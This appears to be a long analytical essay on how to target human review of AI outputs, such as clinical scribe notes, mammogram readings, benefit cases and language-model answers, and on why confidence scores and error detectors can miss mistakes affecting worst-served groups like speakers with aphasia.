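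Suppose the draft for the man with aphasia has a 30% chance of containing a serious error and takes four minutes to check. A reviewer who has only the text would fix such an error 20% of the time. The draft for a fluent patient has a 5% chance of an equally serious error, takes two minutes, and the reviewer would fix the error 80% of the time. The review values, per minute, are

aphasia: 0.30 × 0.20 / 4 = 0.015

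fluent: 0.05 × 0.80 / 2 = 0.020.

The fluent patient's draft ranks first for review, although it is one-sixth as likely to be wrong as the other patient's. But if the clinician goes through the other patient's draft with him, and this raises the chance of correcting an error to 90%, that draft's review value becomes 0.0675 and it ranks first by a wide margin. Applying the rule can therefore lead a clinic to change who does the checking as well as which notes they check.

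Park and colleagues tested the rule on 720 answers to questions about company finances and scientific claims. Half were correct, and the researchers had altered the other half in known ways, for example by changing a number, reversing a trend or overstating how widely a finding applied. With only 144 checks available, ranking by risk alone selected about 142 wrong answers and ranking by review value selected 144, the maximum possible. The two methods were therefore practically equal at finding errors.

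Reviewers could find a definite correction in the source documents for only about 43 of the wrong answers selected by risk, compared with about 102 of those selected by review value. After those corrections, 88.1% of all the wrong answers remained under the risk ranking and 71.6% under the review-value ranking. Random selection would have left 91.1%, only 3 percentage points more than ranking by risk, even though ranking by risk found twice as many wrong answers.

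No people reviewed anything in this test, and its assumptions account for much of the result. The researchers assigned each type of error a chance of repair by hand, from 1.00 for a changed number to 0.09 for an overstated scope. They then scored the outcome with separate rules that counted every changed number as repairable and no overstated scope as repairable. A ranking that puts changed numbers first will therefore score well. When the researchers raised the two components of the hand-set values by 0.2, the advantage vanished (88.8% against 88.1%). The experiment is more useful for showing that a detected error may not be repaired than for estimating how much a real deployer would gain.

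However, the review-value ranking left all 60 overstated claims unchecked, and when errors were weighted by severity, it left more error in place than the risk ranking did. Ranking patients the same way would steer reviewers away from people whose speech is hardest to reconstruct, because errors about them are the hardest to repair. Part of the problem is that Park and colleagues gave no credit for withholding a wrong answer or passing it to someone else. A reviewer who can't tell what the man with aphasia said can still delete the doubtful sentence and ask the clinician to check with him, which removes most of the danger. A clinic that used the rule would need to count such actions as repairs.

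### Ranking single decisions in hiring

*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, published in August 2026, compares review by group with review by a score for each decision. It used a public set of US census records, with an income above $50,000 standing in for a successful application. The researcher trained a simple model to "advance" or "reject" each of 14,653 people, then used an auditing program to score everyone again as if they belonged to the advantaged sex, race and age group. The researcher counted rejected people as harmed if they would have advanced under the second score. About 130 people were harmed by this definition, or 0.9% of decisions.

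Checking the 5% of decisions with the largest difference between the two scores found 55% of the harmed people. Checking 5% of decisions selected by membership of a disadvantaged group found 6%, no better than checking at random. The size of the groups helps explain this result. Women made up a third of the records, non-white people 14.5% and people aged 40 or over 44%. Even with overlap, the three groups probably include more than half of the people in the records, and under the formula above, focusing review on a group that large brings little gain.

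The advantage shrinks for a reviewer who wants to find nearly all the harmed people:

| Share of harmed people found | Decisions to check, ranked by score | Decisions to check, by group |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | 32% |
| 80% | 34% | 57% |
| 90% | 54% | 64% |

The paper's figures don't support its claim that the ranking places nearly all of the harmed decisions in the first part of the queue. A ranking can work very well for a small review budget and still leave the remaining harmed decisions so scattered that finding them takes almost as much work as it would without a ranking.

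The comparison is also easier than the one a clinic would have to make. The auditing program defines harm by comparing two scores, and it has both for everybody. It could simply have listed the rejections that would change, which are under 1% of all decisions and by definition include every harmed person. A clinic can't rerun a visit with the same patient speaking fluently to see whether the note changes. It has to predict its errors from imperfect clues, and the hiring study doesn't test how well anyone can do that. The experiment was also a simulation, with no real applicants or employer.

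### Food-benefit checks and where to look

Knowing where the errors are helps a reviewer much more than knowing only that they exist. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) simulated this difference for SNAP, the US food-benefit programme. From October 2027, states with a payment error rate of 6% or more will have to cover part of the cost of the benefits. The rate counts over- and underpayments together as a share of all benefits. To stay below 6%, a state can have experienced staff recheck some cases before the money goes out.

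The simulation compares three ways of directing those staff. The first ranks cases with a statistical model that estimates the chance of an error from factors such as household size, income and rent. The second uses an AI system that reads the case file and flags discrepancies, such as a wage that doesn't match the payslip. The third combines the two by having staff check flagged cases in order of risk, then search the riskiest unflagged cases. Of the 27 jurisdictions that started at or above 6%, the combination brought 26 below it, risk scores alone 25, and AI flags alone 19. Where the combination and risk scores alone both succeeded, risk scores alone typically cost about seven times as much.

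Even when Chohlas-Wood gave the risk-only approach perfect knowledge of which cases contained errors, it still cost three times as much. The assumed review times and success rates show why. A reviewer takes five minutes to check a flag, 80% of flags are real, and the reviewer corrects 80% of the real ones, which gives 0.128 corrections per minute. Searching one part of a case, such as earned income, takes ten minutes and succeeds half the time, which gives only 0.05 corrections per minute even if that part certainly contains an error.

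The AI's performance here is entirely assumed. The cases came from real audits, but the simulated flags came from the auditors' own findings, with some left out at random and some false ones added. The paper discloses this and varies most of its assumptions, but it gives too little attention to how long an ordinary search takes. In the one real state it describes, experienced staff checked both earned and unearned income in under five minutes per case, while the simulation allows ten minutes for each type of income. When Chohlas-Wood halved the search time, the cost ratio fell from 7 to 3.5. If the ratio kept falling in proportion, it would be below 2 at the real staff's pace, although people who search that fast might also check flags faster or miss more errors.

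An AI system that compares documents can't flag income that an applicant never reported, because the file contains no trace of it. In Massachusetts, the errors that AI flags alone could detect ran out before the state reached the threshold. A program that compares a scribe's clinical note with its transcript would likewise miss a symptom that the recogniser never transcribed.

Another weakness of the combined approach is that when a case has a flag, reviewers check the flag and never search the rest of the case. This is one reason the District of Columbia stayed above 6%. A variant that also searched the unflagged parts of flagged cases brought it below 6%, but at a higher cost in most other places. Similarly, a clinician could correct a single highlighted phrase in the note for the man with aphasia and assume the rest was sound.

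### One reader or two for a mammogram

The best evidence from live use comes from breast cancer screening, although radiologists there read X-ray images and don't correct an AI system's text. European programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram, which is a form of uniform review. The Swedish MASAI trial compared this with a risk-based rule, randomly assigning 105,934 women to one or the other between April 2021 and December 2022.

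*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes a new arrangement in which an AI system scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, which made up 7.2% of the total. For scores of 8 and above, the system also marked suspicious areas, which the radiologists were to look at only after reading the image themselves. Every woman still had at least one human reader, and images the software failed to analyse went to two, as before.

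With AI support, the radiologists made 44.2% fewer readings and found more cancers, 6.4 per 1,000 women compared with 5.0. False alarms were about equally common, at 1.5% and 1.4%. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results, which add two years of follow-up. Interval cancers, which appear after a clear mammogram and before the next one is due, occurred in 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 with standard double reading.

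That difference could easily be chance, since the 95% interval for the ratio runs from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers set out to show that the new arrangement was at most 20% worse, and it narrowly met that standard. They also report that screening with AI found 80.5% of all cancers, compared with 73.8% under double reading. But the AI group also had more cancers in total. The counts in ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) come to 420 in that group and 355 in the other. If some of the extra cancers would never have caused harm, finding them raises the percentage without helping anyone. The safest reading is that radiologists using AI did a little over half the work and missed no more of the dangerous cancers than under double reading, and possibly fewer.

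The trial can't show how much of the increase in detection came from moving the second reader. The AI system also marked suspicious areas, which could have raised detection even with two readers for everyone. The radiologists could see the scores too, and Hernström and colleagues intended the scores to influence them. Cancer is more common among images with high scores, so seeing a high score should weaken the low-prevalence effect. A scribe that marked a note as doubtful might correct a clinician's expectations in the same way, though marking the other notes as reliable could make the clinician less careful with them.

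Dense breast tissue hides tumours on a mammogram, so screening works less well for women who have it. *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* (Hall, 2026) reports that among women with extremely dense breasts, screening found 71.1% of cancers with AI support and 60% without it. The share missed therefore fell from 40% to about 29%, compared with a fall from about 26% to 19.5% among all women. The fall was larger in percentage points for women with extremely dense breasts, but they remained about one and a half times as likely as the average woman with cancer to have it missed. Gommers and colleagues also found the improvement consistent across age groups.

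Nobody can say whether it was consistent across ethnic groups, because the trial didn't record ethnicity. Swedish clinics don't routinely collect this information for privacy reasons, although up to 35% of the women in the target population have an immigrant background. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* offers some reassurance, reporting no systematic demographic disparities when Google's mammography system analysed 115,973 mammograms from Britain's National Health Service. However, that was a different system, and the result concerns its accuracy, not the effects of giving some women one reader and others two.

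A second Swedish trial allows a rough comparison between a group rule and an individual score. In *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening*, Salim, Liu and colleagues (2024) offered an extra MRI scan to women whose mammograms looked clear but had an AI score in the top 6.9%. The 559 scans found 36 cancers, or 64 per 1,000. An earlier Dutch trial had offered scans to women with extremely dense breasts, who are about 8% to 10% of the population, and found 16.5 per 1,000. The two methods selected similar shares of women, but the individual score seems to have found nearly four times as many cancers per scan. The women lived in different countries, and only a third of those invited in Sweden agreed to take part, but these differences would have to be very large to account for the whole gap. The AI score also took into account how far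 dense tissue might be hiding a tumour, so it combined the kind of information used in the group rule with other information about each woman.

A risk score is least useful for the errors that are hardest to see. In *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway*, 92.7% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening had an AI score of 10, but only 40% of the interval cancers did. Under the MASAI rule, the other 60% of interval cancers would have gone to a single reader. Two readers had already missed these cancers, and some were probably invisible or not yet there, so a second reading might have achieved little. Still, when a score mostly agrees with what people already notice, tests will overstate how well it finds what they overlook.

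### Changing the model instead

An engineer might object that the clinic should get a better scribe instead of rearranging its reviewers. Whisper's history supports this objection, since only 12 of the 187 segments still produced invented text after OpenAI's update in late 2023. No plausible redistribution of checks would have removed that many errors, and the clinic would have had to pay for the checks every month.

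In the worked example, moving the checks reduced the number of wrong outputs from 115 to 97. A model that made 16% fewer errors for everyone, a modest improvement by recent standards, would achieve the same total with random review. But moving the checks also reduced the minority's error rate from 5.52% to 1.2%, and matching that with random review would require a model that made 78% fewer errors for the minority. A manager who cares about the total should probably look for a better model first, but one who cares about the worst-served users would need a much better model before moving the checks became unnecessary.

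The updated Whisper may have been that much better. Among speakers with aphasia, the number of failing segments fell from 92 to nine, a drop of 90%. That overstates the improvement because retesting old failures can't reveal new ones. Koenecke and colleagues also reran a random sample of 250 segments, mostly from speakers with aphasia, and found one new hallucination, a mention of a Dorothy Maxwell whom nobody had named. One case is too few to estimate a rate, but if new failures occurred in about 0.4% of segments, they would outnumber the 12 old ones several times over.

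The remaining failures were also more concentrated. Nine of the 12 came from speakers with aphasia, so checking all of that group's segments would have covered 75% of the failures, compared with 49% before the update. Twelve failures is a very small sample, but the pattern is plausible. When a new model removes the easy errors for everyone, the hard ones may remain mainly among people whose speech least resembles the training data. Directing review by group would then be more worthwhile with the better model, even though everyone would need less review.

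An upgrade can also fail to improve results on the hard cases. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares the version of the mammography system from the MASAI trial with a newer one. The newer version gave its highest score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, the share was about the same, at 44.5% compared with 45.0%. A hospital that judged the upgrade by the first figure would wrongly expect it to improve detection of interval cancers too.

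Many clinics can't choose their speech recogniser because it comes inside scribe software they have bought. The company may update it without asking them, and a newer version can be worse for one group of speakers even if it is better on average. These clinics can still decide whose notes get a second check, but they would have to revisit that decision after every update, because a rule based on the old model's errors may send reviewers to the wrong notes. The British trial of Google's mammography system had a similar problem. When the system moved from stored images to live use at 12 sites, the incoming cases differed enough from the earlier ones that the researchers had to reset the threshold.

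## When the model's confidence misses errors in the worst-served group

A deployer that directs review by risk will probably try the model's own confidence first. Speech recognisers and language models already compute a probability for each word they produce, so the score takes almost no extra computation, and nobody has to look up a patient's diagnosis to use it. But it helps the man with aphasia only if the scribe's confidence drops when it gets his words wrong. If the score stays high, the scribe's errors go into his record unreviewed while the clinic's average accuracy looks excellent.

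### How selective classification works

Selective classification is the usual way to act on a model's confidence. The model gives each answer with a confidence score, and the deployer sets a threshold. Answers that reach the threshold stand, and a human decides the rest. Coverage is the share of cases in which the model's answer stands, so low coverage means a lot of human review.

To choose a threshold, the deployer plots an accuracy-coverage curve. They raise the threshold in steps on a test set with known answers and plot the accuracy of the remaining answers against coverage. If wrong answers tend to have low confidence, they drop out first, and accuracy rises as coverage falls.

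Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, describe this process with one number per case, the margin. It equals the confidence score if the answer is right, and minus the confidence score if the answer is wrong. Their score is zero when a model is evenly split between two answers and grows with certainty, so a margin of 3 is a confident right answer and −3 is a confident mistake. A threshold of t sends every case with a margin between −t and t to a human. If F(x) is the share of cases with a margin below x, then for the answers that stand,

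accuracy = (1 − F(t)) / (F(−t) + 1 − F(t)).

The top line counts right answers above the threshold. F(−t) counts the mistakes that are confident enough to escape review.

### Confident mistakes in the worst group

Jones and colleagues trained standard models on five datasets where models tend to learn a misleading shortcut. In chest X-rays, for example, patients with fluid around the lung often have a tube to drain it, so a model can learn to look for the tube. It then misses the fluid in patients without a tube, who may not have received treatment yet. The other datasets were photographs of celebrities (CelebA) and birds (Waterbirds), online comments, and pairs of sentences where the model judges whether one follows from the other (MultiNLI). The researchers defined groups by combining the right answer with the shortcut, such as "fluid, no tube".

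Average accuracy rose on all five datasets as the model decided a smaller share of cases. The worst-served group's accuracy fell on CelebA, moved up and down on three other datasets, and rose slowly on MultiNLI. By the time the model decided only half of all cases on MultiNLI, accuracy had risen from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the next-worst group. The gap between them grew from 12 to 20 percentage points, and the ratio of their error rates grew from 1.5 to 5.

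The worst groups had an unusually large number of confident mistakes. To a model that has learned to look for tubes, an X-ray without one looks like strong evidence that there is no fluid, so nothing lowers its confidence. A made-up example shows the effect on review. Suppose three groups have bell-shaped margins with a standard deviation of 1 and averages of 1, 0.5 and −0.5. With a threshold of 1, every 100 cases divide as follows:

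| | Average margin 1 | Average margin 0.5 | Average margin −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong before review | 16 | 31 | 69 |
| Sent to a human | 48 | 62 | 62 |
| Unreviewed and right | 50 | 31 | 7 |
| Unreviewed and wrong | 2 | 7 | 31 |
| Accuracy of unreviewed answers | 96% | 82% | 18% |

In the last column, accuracy falls from 31% to 18%. Jones and colleagues proved that for symmetric margins of this general shape, a higher threshold raises accuracy if the model starts above 50% and lowers it if the model starts below. The worst group on CelebA started below 50%. A scribe's accuracy is probably above 50% for most of the patients it serves badly, although it might be lower for someone with severe dysarthria.

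The middle column is the more likely situation. This group gets more human checks than the first group, and its unreviewed errors fall from 31 to 7. It is much better off, though the ratio between the two groups' errors rises from about 2 to about 3. Review reduces errors even in the last column, but the accuracy figure doesn't show this improvement because it covers only unchecked answers. For the last group, review is less efficient than random checking, since 62 checks find 38 errors and 62 random checks would find about 43.

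In the earlier worked example, the majority's outputs contain 95 errors and the minority's contain 30. Suppose reviewers spend their 1,000 checks on the outputs with the lowest confidence, and those outputs include 80% of the majority's errors but only 20% of the minority's. At the same catch rate as before, about 59 wrong outputs remain, compared with 115 after random review and 97 after checking all of the minority's outputs. Judged by the total alone, this is the best of the three methods. But the minority's error rate is 5.04%, only slightly below the 5.52% under random review, and 14 times the majority's.

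Combining the two methods could work better than using either alone. Reviewers might check all 500 of the minority's outputs and the 500 majority outputs with the lowest confidence. If those 500 majority outputs include 60% of the majority's errors, about 55 wrong outputs remain, and the minority's error rate is 1.2%.

Jones and colleagues recommend fixing the model. Their training method repeatedly adjusts the model to do better on whichever group currently has the worst results. The groups' accuracies became much more similar, and raising the threshold then helped all of them, though small gaps remained on two datasets. The method requires group labels during training. A scribe's developer could use it with enough labelled recordings of people with aphasia, but a clinic that has bought the finished product can't.

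It's also unclear how well the result carries over to patients. The groups in these datasets are defined partly by the right answer, so the shortcut is guaranteed to suggest the wrong answer for everyone in the worst group. There is no such guarantee for patients with aphasia, because that group isn't defined by the right transcript. Their unusual speech could just as well make a recogniser uncertain, and the threshold would then work as intended.

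### Later tests of a single threshold

Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026), in *The Margin Knows the Background*, repeated the test on three newer models that classify images by comparing them with written descriptions. The earlier problem recurred on Waterbirds. With OpenAI's model and a threshold meant to accept 80% of answers, the worst group's error rate among accepted answers was 28.1%. It would have been 22.7% if the same numbers of right and wrong answers had been accepted without regard to group. Changing only the background behind a bird changed the model's confidence.

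On a second dataset, with 60 kinds of object in six settings, Sahoo and colleagues found no clear excess of this kind. They also tried a different confidence score. On Waterbirds, it made coverage much more even between groups but raised overall error by 1.5 to 2.3 percentage points. On the second dataset, it raised the error rate in the worst setting by 5.4 to 6.6 points. A confidence score's fairness on one task is therefore not enough reason for a deployer to choose it for another.

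Some researchers treat low coverage itself as the harm. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) objects that confidence thresholds have a disparate impact on small subgroups, and *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025), which also considers discrimination law, warns that uncertainty is often highest for under-represented groups. Low coverage is a burden if people face a delay or get no service when the model abstains, but it gives the group extra help if a clinician then reads the note more carefully.

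Equal coverage also does not prove that a threshold works equally well for every group. In *Knowing When to Defer* (2025), a study of software that predicts how school students will answer questions, the models withheld 19% to 22% of predictions for every gender category. The range was wider across year groups, from 15% to 18% in the younger years and 22% to 29% in the older ones. These figures do not measure a group's confident mistakes, which are among the predictions the models did not withhold.

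### What a confidence of 90% means in different groups

A confidence score is calibrated if outputs with a score of 90% are right 90% of the time. It can be calibrated overall and still be wrong for a small group. Suppose 95% of the outputs scored at 90% come from the majority and are right 91% of the time, while the other 5% come from the minority and are right 71% of the time. Together they are right 90% of the time, so the score looks calibrated when checked on the whole population. But a 90% threshold for skipping human review would let through more than three times as many errors per output for the minority.

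A score can also rank answers well but be badly calibrated. In *Shared Doubt*, Kyriakou, Ulmer and Titov (2026) used questions in French to train a probe, a small program that predicts from a language model's internal activity whether the model's answer is right. They then tested the probe in other languages. To measure ranking, they used the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

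On one set of questions, Qwen3-8B was right 18% of the time in both French and Spanish, and the probe separated right answers from wrong ones equally well in both languages, with an AUROC of 0.82. But the average difference between confidence and actual accuracy was 12 percentage points in French and 20 in Spanish, so a threshold chosen on French answers could let through a quite different share of errors in Spanish.

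Ordinary training can create such differences. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) reports that training a model to follow instructions in widely used languages also raised its confidence in languages with little training text, where accuracy improved slightly or not at all. Confident wording is a poor substitute for a confidence score. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) reports that about 15% of the answers GPT-4o expressed with strong certainty were wrong, and that how confidently two Llama models worded their answers was essentially unrelated to their accuracy.

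One fix is to rank outputs by confidence within each group. Hossen, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?*, tested this on questions in English, Bangla, Hindi and Urdu, using a larger model in place of the human reviewer. When they sent the least confident answers from all four languages to the larger model, the share sent differed between languages by up to 30 percentage points. Giving each language the same quota removed this difference and reduced overall accuracy only slightly.

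Equal quotas are not obviously fairer, though. If a model makes more mistakes in Urdu, Urdu speakers should get more of the human reviews, and an equal quota could reduce their share. Quotas make most sense when a deployer doesn't yet know the error rates and has reason to think the confidence scores are not comparable between groups.

Neither method works if the model's confidence doesn't predict its errors. On a test of knowledge and reasoning, low confidence was barely better than chance at identifying the errors that the larger model could fix, with an average AUROC of 0.51. When half of the questions went to the larger model, choosing them by confidence gave an accuracy of 20% to 25%, while choosing perfectly would have given 33% to 36%. Confidence was more useful for sorting texts by topic, where the average AUROC was 0.71. These were very small models, but a deployer with a large one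 would still need to test how well confidence predicts errors on its own task.

### Hallucination detectors in five languages

A separate detector may catch errors better than the model's own confidence score. In *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on four language models answering questions in English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. They counted every wrong answer as a hallucination. Some detectors used the model's internal activity, and others measured how much its answers varied when the same question was repeated.

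The detectors' performance fell much less than the models' accuracy. On questions about capital cities, average accuracy fell from 77% in English to about 26% in Urdu, while the AUROC of one detector based on the model's internal activity fell from 0.79 to about 0.70. The gap between the two declines was smaller on multiple-choice humanities questions, where accuracy was 36% lower in Bengali than in English and the detector's AUROC was 22% lower.

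These percentages make the detectors look somewhat more robust than they are. Since guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, a fall from 0.79 to 0.70 removes more than a quarter of the detector's advantage over guessing. Equal detection, like equal review, would still leave more errors uncaught in some languages than in others. A detector that found 70% of the wrong answers in each language would miss about 7 wrong answers per 100 questions in English and 22 in Urdu.

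The good results also depended on training the detector with examples in the user's language. When Datta and colleagues trained a similar detector only on English, its average AUROC for capital cities was 0.80 in English and about 0.52 in Urdu, so random checks would have served Urdu speakers nearly as well. Training on all five languages recovered most of the loss.

The French probe transferred to Spanish without any such collapse. Spanish is much closer to French than Urdu is to English, but the two probes also used different layers of the model. Datta and colleagues used the final layer. Kyriakou and colleagues gave their probe access to all the layers, and it relied mostly on the middle ones, where different languages seem to share more of their representation. A better probe design might therefore reduce the need for examples in every language.

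Detectors that read a model's internal activity generally did better than those that compared repeated answers. But a clinic using a commercial assistant doesn't usually have access to that activity, so it would have to rely on the supplier to build the detector and test it in Urdu.

### Speech recognisers' confidence

Confidence scores can help people reviewing a scribe's notes find errors only if the recogniser is less confident about the words it gets wrong. Kuhn, Kersken and Zimmermann (2025), in *Evaluating ASR Confidence Scores for Automated Error Detection in User-Assisted Correction Interfaces*, tested nine recognisers on English recordings. They used the correct answers to choose the best confidence threshold for each transcript, which no clinic could do. Even so, the flags caught between 36% and 64% of the errors, depending on the recogniser, and about half of the flagged words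 were correct.

Those figures exclude words the recogniser left out, which have no confidence score because they aren't in the transcript. When a recogniser drops the "no" from "no chest pain", there is no word to flag.

Kuhn and colleagues also asked 36 people to correct German transcripts. Participants removed 47% of the errors without highlighting and 48% when the software underlined doubtful words. With a higher threshold that underlined more words, they removed 45%. They worked in real time and couldn't replay the audio, so reviewers with more time might benefit more from highlighting. Still, a risk signal that ranks words moderately well may do little to help reviewers.

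None of these results compare groups of speakers. Kuhn and colleagues cite research suggesting that confidence becomes less reliable as a recogniser's accuracy declines, which would make it least reliable for the worst-served speakers. Some indirect evidence for this comes from impaired speech. Muller, Ortiz Barrañón and Roberts (2026), in *Phonological Subspace Collapse Is Aetiology-Specific and Cross-Lingually Stable*, found that recognisers' average confidence was 0.920 for speakers without dysarthria, 0.918 for mild cases, 0.890 for moderate ones and 0.811 for severe ones.

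That is a small decline next to the error rates that Alsayegh and Masood measured on commercial services, which got more than half the words wrong for speakers with severe dysarthria. The comparison is only suggestive, because the recognisers and recordings were different and average confidence is not a prediction of word accuracy. Muller and colleagues also found that confidence was more closely related to how fast people spoke than to most measures of how distinctly they spoke. A threshold might therefore flag the slow speech of the man with aphasia but miss someone who talks at a normal pace and slurs the consonants.

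*Confidence-Guided Error Correction for Disordered Speech Recognition* (Hernandez, Arias-Vergara and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a high-confidence error. A speaker said "What Apple trading at", and the recogniser wrote "trained" instead of "trading" with a confidence of 0.96. It gave "Apple", which was correct, a confidence of 0.93, so a reviewer who started with the least certain word would have checked "Apple" before "trained".

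Confidence scores did carry useful information in their study, which used a language model to correct transcripts of people with mild to moderate dysarthria. Without the scores, the model changed so many correct words that the word error rate rose from 10.8% to 20.0%. With them, the rate was 10.6%, so their main benefit was to keep the model from changing words that were already correct.

The same threshold would have worked very differently on two of their collections. Utterances with below-average confidence had a mean score of 0.954 in one collection, while those with above-average confidence had a mean of 0.956 in the other. A score of about 0.955 was therefore relatively low in the first and relatively high in the second, although both contained impaired speech.

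Whisper's built-in checks are poor at detecting hallucinations, or invented text. In *From Text Metrics to Model Internals*, Jasiński, Barański and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on three values that Whisper-large-v3 uses to check its own output, including its average word probability. The classifier's F1 score, which is high only if a detector finds most hallucinations and raises few false alarms, was 23.6%. Flagging every recording would have scored higher. A detector using Whisper's internal activity scored 65.5%. It found 63% of the recordings with hallucinations, and 68% of its alarms were correct. Jasiński and colleagues don't report results by speaker group, so it is unclear whether the improvement extends to people with aphasia.

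Disagreement between two transcripts is a sign of error that doesn't require access to the model. In *Enabling automatic transcription of child-centered audio recordings from real-world environments*, Kocharov, Galama and Räsänen (2025) compared the output of a small and a large Whisper model on adult speech in noisy homes. They combined the difference with confidence scores and measures of sound quality to decide which transcripts to trust. Keeping 30% of the speech lowered the average word error rate from 51% to 16%. A clinic would send the other 70% to a reviewer.

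Comparing two runs of the same model, as Koenecke and colleagues did, finds invented sentences better than misheard words, because misheard words tend to recur in both runs. It might therefore protect a patient whose pauses prompt inventions better than one whose consonants the recogniser mishears. Comparing two different models could work better for the second patient, because they may not mishear the same words. No published test appears to compare how well confidence or disagreement between transcripts finds errors for speakers with and without impairments on the same task, which is the evidence a clinic would most need.

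### Safeguards for directing human effort

Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*, study how to divide a reviewer's effort within a single document. An AI model first scores every aspect of the document, and a rule then selects a few aspects for a human to judge. In its simplest form, the rule ranks each aspect by

value of asking a human = (relevance to the outcome)² × (variation in human judgments that the AI score doesn't predict).

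If an AI model scores everyone two points too high, this rule can handle the error because a statistical adjustment can subtract the two points. But if the model scores only people writing in a second language two points too low, an adjustment that doesn't account for language can't correct the error, and the rule may not send those cases for human review.

Tan and colleagues tested the rule on 3,408 papers submitted to a machine learning conference. Human judgments on three of ten aspects predicted a paper's average review score about as well as judgments on all ten. The test was retrospective. The researchers used a language model to extract the human judgments from existing reviews, and they acknowledge that this probably makes the results look better than they should.

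They warn that if the AI signal is biased with respect to language, writing style or institutional resources, the rule can give some groups' work less human scrutiny. Agreement with past human scores wouldn't reveal this, since those scores may contain the same bias. They propose first that a human make the final decision, with the ability to see which aspects nobody checked and to order a full review. They also recommend telling people that AI helps direct the review, and asking reviewers for their own judgment before showing them the AI's reasons. That order is hard to achieve with a scribe, because the reviewer is checking the draft itself.

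Another safeguard is to always send certain subjects to a human. The rule never selected ethics, because fewer than 4% of the reviews discussed it, so its scores barely varied. Always including it required one more human judgment per paper and left the predictions almost unchanged. A clinic could likewise have a human always check allergies and doses, or the notes of patients whose speech the recogniser is known to handle badly.

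Tan and colleagues also call for checking errors and review rates separately in each subgroup, and for full human review of a random sample, which can find confident mistakes that no signal flagged. They did not test either measure. A small random sample would not be enough for a small group. If the clinic in the worked example used 100 of its 1,000 checks on random notes, only about five of those notes would belong to the minority. There would be a nearly three-in-four chance that none of the five contained an error.

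## What it takes to measure a difference between groups

Five notes are far too few to show whether a scribe makes more errors for one group of patients than for others. The number of notes a clinic needs depends on how common errors are and how large the difference is, and it can exceed the number the clinic writes in a decade. Even a large sample isn't enough on its own, because reviewers may miss more errors in one group's notes, the notes they check may differ from the ones they skip, and the clinic may not know which patients belong to the group.

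### Sample size

In 2023, Whisper invented text in 1.7% of segments from speakers with aphasia and 1.2% of segments from controls. Suppose these are the true rates and a deployer wants to detect the difference in its own recordings. By convention, it accepts a 5% risk of announcing a difference that doesn't exist (the significance level) and wants an 80% chance of finding one that does (the power). On the usual bell-curve approximation, the true gap then has to be 2.8 times its standard error, the typical amount by which chance moves the measured gap. Of this, 1.96 covers the significance level and 0.84 the power. With n outputs from each group and error rates p_A and p_B,

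n = 2.8² × [p_A(1 − p_A) + p_B(1 − p_B)] / (p_B − p_A)²

= 7.84 × (0.0119 + 0.0167) / 0.005² ≈ 9,000.

Reviewers would have to check about 9,000 outputs from each group. Small differences require large samples because the sample-size formula divides by the square of the difference. For the worked example's error rates of 6% and 1%, about 210 outputs per group are enough.

If group B produces only 1% of all outputs and the deployer samples at random, 99 of every 100 reviewed outputs come from other people. The sample then pins down everyone else's error rate almost exactly, so fewer outputs from group B will do. With p for the overall error rate, which is close to 1.2%,

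n_B ≈ [1.96 √(p(1 − p)) + 0.84 √(p_B(1 − p_B))]² / (p_B − p_A)² ≈ 4,200.

The first term uses p because the test calculates how far group B's observed error rate could vary by chance if its true rate were the same as everyone else's. To collect 4,200 outputs from 1% of the traffic, reviewers have to check about 420,000 in all.

| Error rates | Equal samples, per group | Equal samples, total | Random sample, from group B | Random sample, total |
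|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7% and 1.2% | 9,000 | 18,000 | 4,200 | 420,000 |
| 6% and 1% | 210 | 420 | 64 | 6,400 |

The 64 outputs in the second row would contain only about four errors, and one more or fewer would change the measured rate by 1.6 percentage points. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against bell-curve approximations with fewer than a few hundred data points, so a careful deployer would check more than 64.

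A single clinic can't detect the smaller gap. Suppose it writes 10,000 notes a year and 0.6% of them are for people with aphasia, their share of the US population. That makes 60 notes a year, so the clinic would need 70 years to collect 4,200, even if someone carefully audited every note. The clinic could detect a gap of 6% against 1% in a little over a year.

Oversampling reduces the number of reviews needed by making the small group a larger share of the sample than it is of all outputs. Drawing 9,000 outputs from each group takes 18,000 reviews instead of 420,000, a 96% reduction. The deployer has to know who belongs to the small group before it draws the sample. It also can't use the sample's error rate as the overall error rate, because half of the sample comes from people who produce 1% of the outputs.

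The reduction in human ratings is much smaller when the aim is a single average for all outputs. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) considers a design in which an AI judge rates every output and people rate a sample. Its stratified sampling collects more human ratings for the kinds of output where the AI judge predicts them poorly. Compared with one sampling rate for everything, this reduced the number of human ratings by up to 12.9%. That reduction came when the AI's ratings explained 80% of the variation in human ratings for one kind of output and 10% for the other. When they explained 60% and 30%, the reduction was only about 2%.

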